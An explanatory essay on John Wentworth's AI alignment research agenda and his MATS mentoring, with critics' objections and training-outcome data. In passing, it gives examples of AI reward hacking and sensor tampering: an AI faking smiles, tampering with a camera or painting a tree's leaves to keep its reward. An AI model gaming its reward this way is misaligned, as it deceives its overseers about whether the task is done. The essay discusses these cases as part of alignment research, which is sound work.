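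The three lines of work have since diverged. Christiano left for a US government post in 2024, and the research group he founded kept looking for formal explanations of how networks behave. In 2021, Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, a theory for inferring the order of events from data without being told which variables to use. Of the three, Wentworth has kept working on the problem most directly.

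He still expects quite different minds to settle on the same concepts, and a box of gas shows why they might. Its molecules collide chaotically, so small uncertainties about their motion soon grow until only a few of the quantities an observer knew, such as the total energy, are useful for prediction. That holds for a human or a superintelligence, so both have reason to think in terms of energy. Wentworth spent most of 2023 and 2024 on "natural latents", a mathematical account of summaries like total energy. An observer can work out a natural latent from many separate parts of the system, and once they know it, looking at one part reveals nothing more about the others.

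Natural latents help identify which quantities matter, but they don't give the laws relating those quantities or explain how a neural network stores them. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls them the first rigorous foothold on the problem, or arguably the only one, and says he is now looking for the next. The bottleneck he had recommended to his trainees more than three years earlier was still blocking him. This fits his view that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that solving it would unblock the strategies above it in the tree.

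### How he judges a project

Wentworth wrote up his standards in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (July 2022) after a session in which the summer trainees presented their ideas. The principle he considers most important is to tackle the hard parts of alignment directly, which was also the point of Hamming's questions. He says people usually avoid the hard parts by leaving them to a future AI, while others argue that there isn't time or go into recruitment hoping someone else will tackle them. He concedes that these summaries are not charitable.

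Wentworth uses "hard part" to mean a failure that keeps recurring and that nobody has any idea how to fix. Trying out weak ideas is useful mainly for finding these hard parts. Once researchers know them well enough to try to avoid them, he thinks they have little left to learn from weak ideas and should stop trying them out. When a workaround fails, the hard part is still there and the field is no better off.

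His other principles are about how to do the work:

- Start with an intuitive story about what you expect to find, even if it turns out to be wrong.
- Turn the vague concepts in that story into precise ones, which he considers the bulk of the job.
- Discover the right units of analysis instead of assuming them. Chu, one of the trainees, suggested changing one recognisable thing in a network's environment and seeing what changes in the trained network.
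- Look inside the system as well as at its behaviour.

The second and third of these have opposite aims, and he intends them for different people. Some researchers stay abstract and never define anything, while others settle on a convenient definition too early.

### Why people work under the streetlight

By December 2024, when he published *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth believed that most of the field was streetlighting. He mostly takes that as given in the essay and tries to explain how it happened, starting with how careers develop.

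Alice and Bob are imaginary computer science graduates who enter the field through a program such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people rely on are wrong. After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. After a few months he has some toy results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. His results are easy to see, though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

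When this happens across a field, mostly people like Bob remain, even if everyone involved is honest and sensible. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones, since the selection works the same way whether or not they are. He sees a similar effect at AI companies. A chief executive who wants to be the first to build powerful AI, when presented with two theories of the risk, will tend to adopt the one that allows the race to continue.

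Selection doesn't explain why newcomers turn to easy problems so early, so Wentworth adds a psychological account. Carol, also imaginary, is studying the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI could tamper with its sensors. People might then never notice the problem, and they couldn't fix it by trial and error. She wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't depend on the sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Only afterwards does she find a reason, perhaps that the easier version is a useful step or that future AI will handle the rest. Wentworth says that people reliably did something similar at a workshop where they had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. They added an assumption that made the puzzle simpler, then insisted that the puzzle was impossible without that assumption.

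Researchers could test the account of Alice and Bob by following what happens to people who start on harder and easier problems. Carol's story is harder to test because Wentworth thinks anyone who flinches will always find a justification, and will find another if someone refutes the first. A researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem would look the same from outside.

Alice's case complicates his advice to newcomers. She went straight to a problem he considers central, understood it, and left without contributing anything. He therefore thinks the field also needs people who can see how to make progress on such problems, which he believes takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist.

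## What critics dispute and what the results show

### Are the popular ideas dead ends?

Wentworth's guess that 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with the same idea comes from *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (Wentworth, 2022), where he argued against funding everyone who wants to try alignment research. Venture capitalists can afford many failures because a few successes pay for the rest, but only if their investments don't all fail for the same reason. If ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. If all ten are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is still 10%.

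Evan Hubinger, who mentored in the same summer program, granted that nobody yet knew how to make an AI that reliably helps to align other AIs, but he considered every version of the idea a reasonable direction. His objection was that newcomers offer these ideas as solutions when they are "entire research topics unto themselves". Someone who proposes training one AI to interpret another still has to find a question to work on within that topic. Wentworth would have that person look for the flaw in the proposal and move on, while Hubinger would point them to the topic's open problems.

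Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons, because people reason badly without experiments. His example was rewarding an AI whenever it makes you smile. The obvious fear is that the AI would learn to force or fake the smiles. Pope agreed that the idea is terrible and would probably fail, but said nobody had explained, step by step, why it must fail.

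Wentworth replied that in a field this young, nobody can prove that an idea works or that it fails. He said most people should drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, but one or two can stay with it in case everyone else is wrong.

He also thinks people misunderstand what a counterexample is for. Powerful AI will bring surprises, so a strategy that can't survive a surprise will fail. Newcomers often answer an objection by saying that the particular failure is unlikely, when they should ask how many other failures resemble it. In the example of the AI that looks after a tree, the owner could stop the AI tampering with the camera, but it could still paint the leaves, because its reward depends on how the tree looks. This is a good reason to take unlikely counterexamples seriously. But someone has to judge how far each one generalises, and Pope complains that people make such judgments badly.

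Wentworth also answers that there is often plenty of evidence already, even if nobody has run an official experiment. In one winter 2022 exercise, trainees picked an alignment strategy and looked for its closest real-world counterpart. For debate between AI systems, that was the jury trial. Wentworth takes the unreliability of juries as a bad sign for debate. In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, the trainee Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. That caution seems right, because researchers can retrain AI debaters and run the same debate a thousand times, which courts can't do with lawyers and trials.

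The argument resumed in December 2024, when Wentworth accused most of the field of streetlighting. One commenter compared him to the language researchers who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. Those researchers had a point, since the networks often failed at simple reasoning, but they wrongly concluded that the networks were no progress towards real intelligence. The commenter added that most papers on making AI more capable are useless too, yet that field has moved alarmingly fast.

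Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work is what spreads. He suggested asking whether a piece of research would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem, since solving it would change many things unpredictably. The commenter then named several kinds of research that might pass this test, and the two agreed about one of them. Wentworth said that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This is a large concession because it makes part of the dispute about how much time the field has.

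He called the other kinds basically useless for aligning an AI much smarter than people, apart from one theory of how networks learn. These kinds included training small models to misbehave in order to study them, and finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He didn't argue the point in detail, and said in *The Field of AI Alignment* that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. Another commenter complained that critics like Wentworth keep restating one general objection without working through the papers. Such an objection is of little use to researchers if they can't tell from it where their own project goes wrong.

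Some people who share his interest in theory also objected. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a theory conference, as a place where people make progress on the hard problems. One of its organisers called his blanket dismissal unfair and uninformed. The organiser thought theory might arrive too late or never deliver, in which case experimental work might succeed instead. The organiser also quoted Adam Shai, who thinks people who reject the mainstream approach have to show they can do better. Shai considers trying ideas on real systems one of the main ways researchers find out they are fooling themselves.

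Scholars in the MATS program have since produced some evidence about using AI to study AI. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that MATS features on its site, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained a small network to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In automated tests, these features scored as easier to interpret than those found by rival methods. On one language task, the team could also pinpoint more finely than before which features caused the model's behaviour. This is a modest version of the idea Wentworth calls bad, but it also follows his advice to discover a network's units instead of assuming that they are neurons. Interpreting features on one task is still far from finding an AI's goals.

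AI systems can also find flaws that people have missed. In December 2025, Winnie Xiao and colleagues had two AI agents examine 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents found two new weaknesses in contracts that had no known ones. The researchers could check an exploit by running it in a simulation and seeing whether it took the money. There may be no such check for a flaw in an alignment plan, and that is where Wentworth expects handing the work over to AI to fail.

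Researchers could settle some of this with an experiment based on Wentworth's own test for useful research. They could take methods developed on one generation of AI models, write down which ones they expect to work on the next, and then try them. If most of the methods he dismisses kept working as the models changed, he would have less reason to call them dead ends, though success on today's models wouldn't guarantee success on much more capable ones.

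### Do trainees inherit their mentor's mistakes?

For two days in the summer of 2022, Wentworth's trainees practised predicting what he would object to in an idea. They spent a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. Wentworth called the exercise "train a shoulder John", after the small adviser on a cartoon character's shoulder. Someone who learns to do this can criticise their own plans when the mentor isn't there. Nicholas Kross, a commenter who had tried the exercise at a conference, said it helped them give up their early ideas, which turned out to be research topics rather than ideas, a problem Hubinger also diagnosed.

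The statistician Radford Neal asked what happens if the mentor is wrong. He imagined a newcomer proposing ideas and hearing why each one won't work, until they propose one that nobody has thought of. But the field may instead need someone to notice that one of those dismissals is mistaken. Neal thought people were more likely to notice the mistake when they read the dismissal in a paper, because it is easier to question a paper than a mentor in person.

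Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, worried more about the concepts people pick up. He thought alignment research had on average suffered from too many people having an imaginary Yudkowsky in their heads, which led them to think in a crude version of his terms. They might constantly disagree with Yudkowsky and still divide up the problem the way he does.

Wentworth told Neal that he gives trainees very little feedback on the content of their ideas, because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He prefers them to look for flaws with their peers. He made an exception for the few days of intensive feedback, which he called building a "John model" so that trainees would keep his views separate from their own. He thought this had worked. Several times when he disagreed with one participant, the participant answered that they had predicted this from their John model, so they could evidently predict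 his view without sharing it.

This is a reasonable answer to Neal but a weaker one to Kulveit, and Wentworth conceded that it wasn't quite direct evidence that people had kept their own concepts. His trainees' choice of problems gives Kulveit some support. Even without a list of proposals to argue over, Garrett, Chu and Johannes settled on defining agency, optimisation and value, which are close to Wentworth's own subjects. They may have been right to choose these problems, or spending the summer with Wentworth may have influenced them.

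If a mentor passes on a mistake to a dozen people, their projects can also all fail for the same reason, which is the problem Wentworth began with. Another commenter, GeneSmith, thought this would get worse if people saw the training as a fast track, because the most talented newcomers would compete to get in and few would learn any other way. Wentworth's description of his hands-off approach satisfied GeneSmith. But the worry applies more to MATS as a whole than to one mentor's group, since MATS had about 60 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers.

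MATS tries to limit the damage by backing many agendas, which it calls a "diverse portfolio of research bets", but this does not protect against a mistake that every mentor shares. It judges a mentor's agenda by how much the field would learn from trying it and how likely it is to reduce the risk of catastrophe. MATS also considers how its choices shift the balance of the field. More than half of that winter's final presentations were about interpretability, so MATS planned to reduce that share.

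Some people think a field can have too much variety. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argued that, with limited time and money, five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment would be about right, and perhaps fewer. A MATS organiser replied that the program trains scholars in breadth, depth and originality, and doesn't try to maximise originality. Its originality training included builder/breaker and asking how you would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, both of which resemble Wentworth's exercises. Scholars with different mentors were therefore learning similar ways to look for flaws in a plan.

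By December 2024 Wentworth wanted more separation from the existing field. He suggested recruiting physicists and having them form a mostly separate community, so that they would encourage each other to work on the hard problems. This might protect them from the field's bad habits, but it would also leave fewer outsiders to notice any bad habits the group developed itself.

A mentor could test for inherited mistakes by giving trainees a set of arguments, a few of them unsound, against well-known proposals. If trainees who had done the shoulder exercise caught fewer of the unsound arguments than those who hadn't, Neal's worry would be justified.

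### Can weeks of training replace years of study?

In September 2022 Wentworth estimated that the summer program had shortened the median participant's Path of Alignment Maturity by about three years, from a normal length he put at about five. He called this a very tentative and subjective impression. If the estimate held for all of the dozen or so participants, the program saved about 36 years of work. Commenter Zach Stein-Perlman asked why Wentworth wasn't prioritizing the program over his own research. Wentworth answered that he still valued the research more, because the field couldn't grow very far without a paradigm, and finding one was a technical problem.

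He based the estimate on the participants' project ideas, which seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. But he had just spent days teaching them to predict his objections, so they would bring him fewer ideas he disliked whether or not their judgment had improved. Elsewhere in the discussion, he suggested that programs could measure progress by how often people switch projects, as long as nobody aims at the measure directly. Most of his participants switched several times, but he had encouraged them to.

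Wentworth later became much less hopeful. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that he had tried to some extent to train people and had concluded that there "just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". He blamed the field's recruitment, which drew heavily on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought most of the science students recruited this way didn't know enough to see where to start on the hard problems.

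The two judgments can both be true. A person might learn in one summer to stop proposing unworkable ideas and still lack the mathematics to come up with a good one. The year of training that Wentworth proposed in *MATS Models* already included technical study, but he seems to have stopped hoping that exercises could replace most of that study.

A second group went through the training in late 2022. It lasted six weeks, with four online sessions a week, usually about an hour each, so participants had little more than 24 hours of workshops plus some homework. According to Rohan, in the best exercises people had to make something. In one, groups of two or three tried to define the boundary of an agent, or what separates it from its surroundings. They then made the definition more precise, looked for mistakes and considered what would go wrong if an AI's safety depended on it. Rohan had never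 thought of trying this and found it surprisingly manageable. Rohan also wanted to repeat an exercise in which participants wrote down everything they knew about alignment, which had lasted only about an hour.

The experiments went worst. Participants trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then calculated how sharply its error rises when its internal numbers change in different directions. Two days later they ran more experiments to work out what they had been measuring. Rohan didn't get far with either session, and another participant recalled the group struggling with the same exercises. Wentworth replied that many of the workshops had needed more time, and that his lectures on applied linear algebra covered what people had found hard, but he hadn't recorded them early enough for this group. So people couldn't finish the exercises that most needed technical background,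 which fits his later view better than his earlier one.

Wentworth thought the workshop on conjectures was the only one he had really got wrong. A conjecture needs some properties that you assume and others that you claim follow from them. Many participants turned an intuitive idea into a formal definition and stopped there, which is like defining prime numbers without claiming that there are infinitely many. Rohan couldn't think of a suitable claim quickly and did the exercise with one that didn't really make sense. Wentworth had run this workshop successfully before with people selected differently, and said this group had needed very different things from it. Another group with another teacher might therefore get quite different results from the same instructions.

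At the end of the six weeks, Rohan had learned to prefer theory and writing to experiments but still couldn't make a good plan, being unsure how to divide time between further study and research. It is reasonable for a newcomer to be unsure about this, but the training was meant to help with that decision.

### What the participants did next

Thomas Larsen joined Wentworth's summer 2022 group and then worked with Nate Soares in a later one. In a testimonial for MATS, Larsen says the program helped him learn about alignment more than three times as fast as he otherwise would have. He had been planning to study infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents should handle uncertainty, because he liked the mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. Afterwards he felt able to focus on the most important parts. This is the change Wentworth was hoping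 for, although Larsen credits MATS as a whole and had two mentors.

Larsen continued his research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. His training may well have helped him choose better problems, but he didn't choose the technical bottleneck that Wentworth had recommended.

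Johannes Treutlein, who spent the same summer in Hubinger's group, also did well. He wrote a paper with Hubinger, started a doctorate and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Neither career is much evidence of which mentor's methods were better, since MATS chose both men as examples to advertise the program and both were promising enough to get in.

MATS has better data on later groups. It surveyed the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24, when Wentworth was not a mentor. They rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale:

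| Skill | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | 1.93 |
| Depth of technical skill | 1.53 |
| Research taste, or judgment about what to work on | 1.35 |
| Explaining how their work would reduce the risk | 1.25 |

The skills closest to choosing a good problem improved least. People may find it harder to notice progress in their own judgment than in what they know, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Mentors thought 77% of the scholars they assessed could publish as first author at a top conference within a year. But Wentworth says this sort of visible success can keep people on the wrong problem.

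The same survey asked scholars what they would most likely have done without MATS. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said independent research with one. More than a third therefore thought they would probably have done alignment research that winter anyway.

Wentworth had no control group in 2022, but MATS could run a controlled comparison because it turns away many capable people. It accepted 15% of its 429 applicants that winter. It could offer a short course of the exercises to a random half of those who just missed out, then collect project proposals from both halves a year later. Researchers who disagree about alignment, such as Wentworth and Hubinger, could grade the proposals without knowing who had taken the course. If both preferred the trained group's proposals, the benefit couldn't simply be that trainees had learned what Wentworth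 likes.
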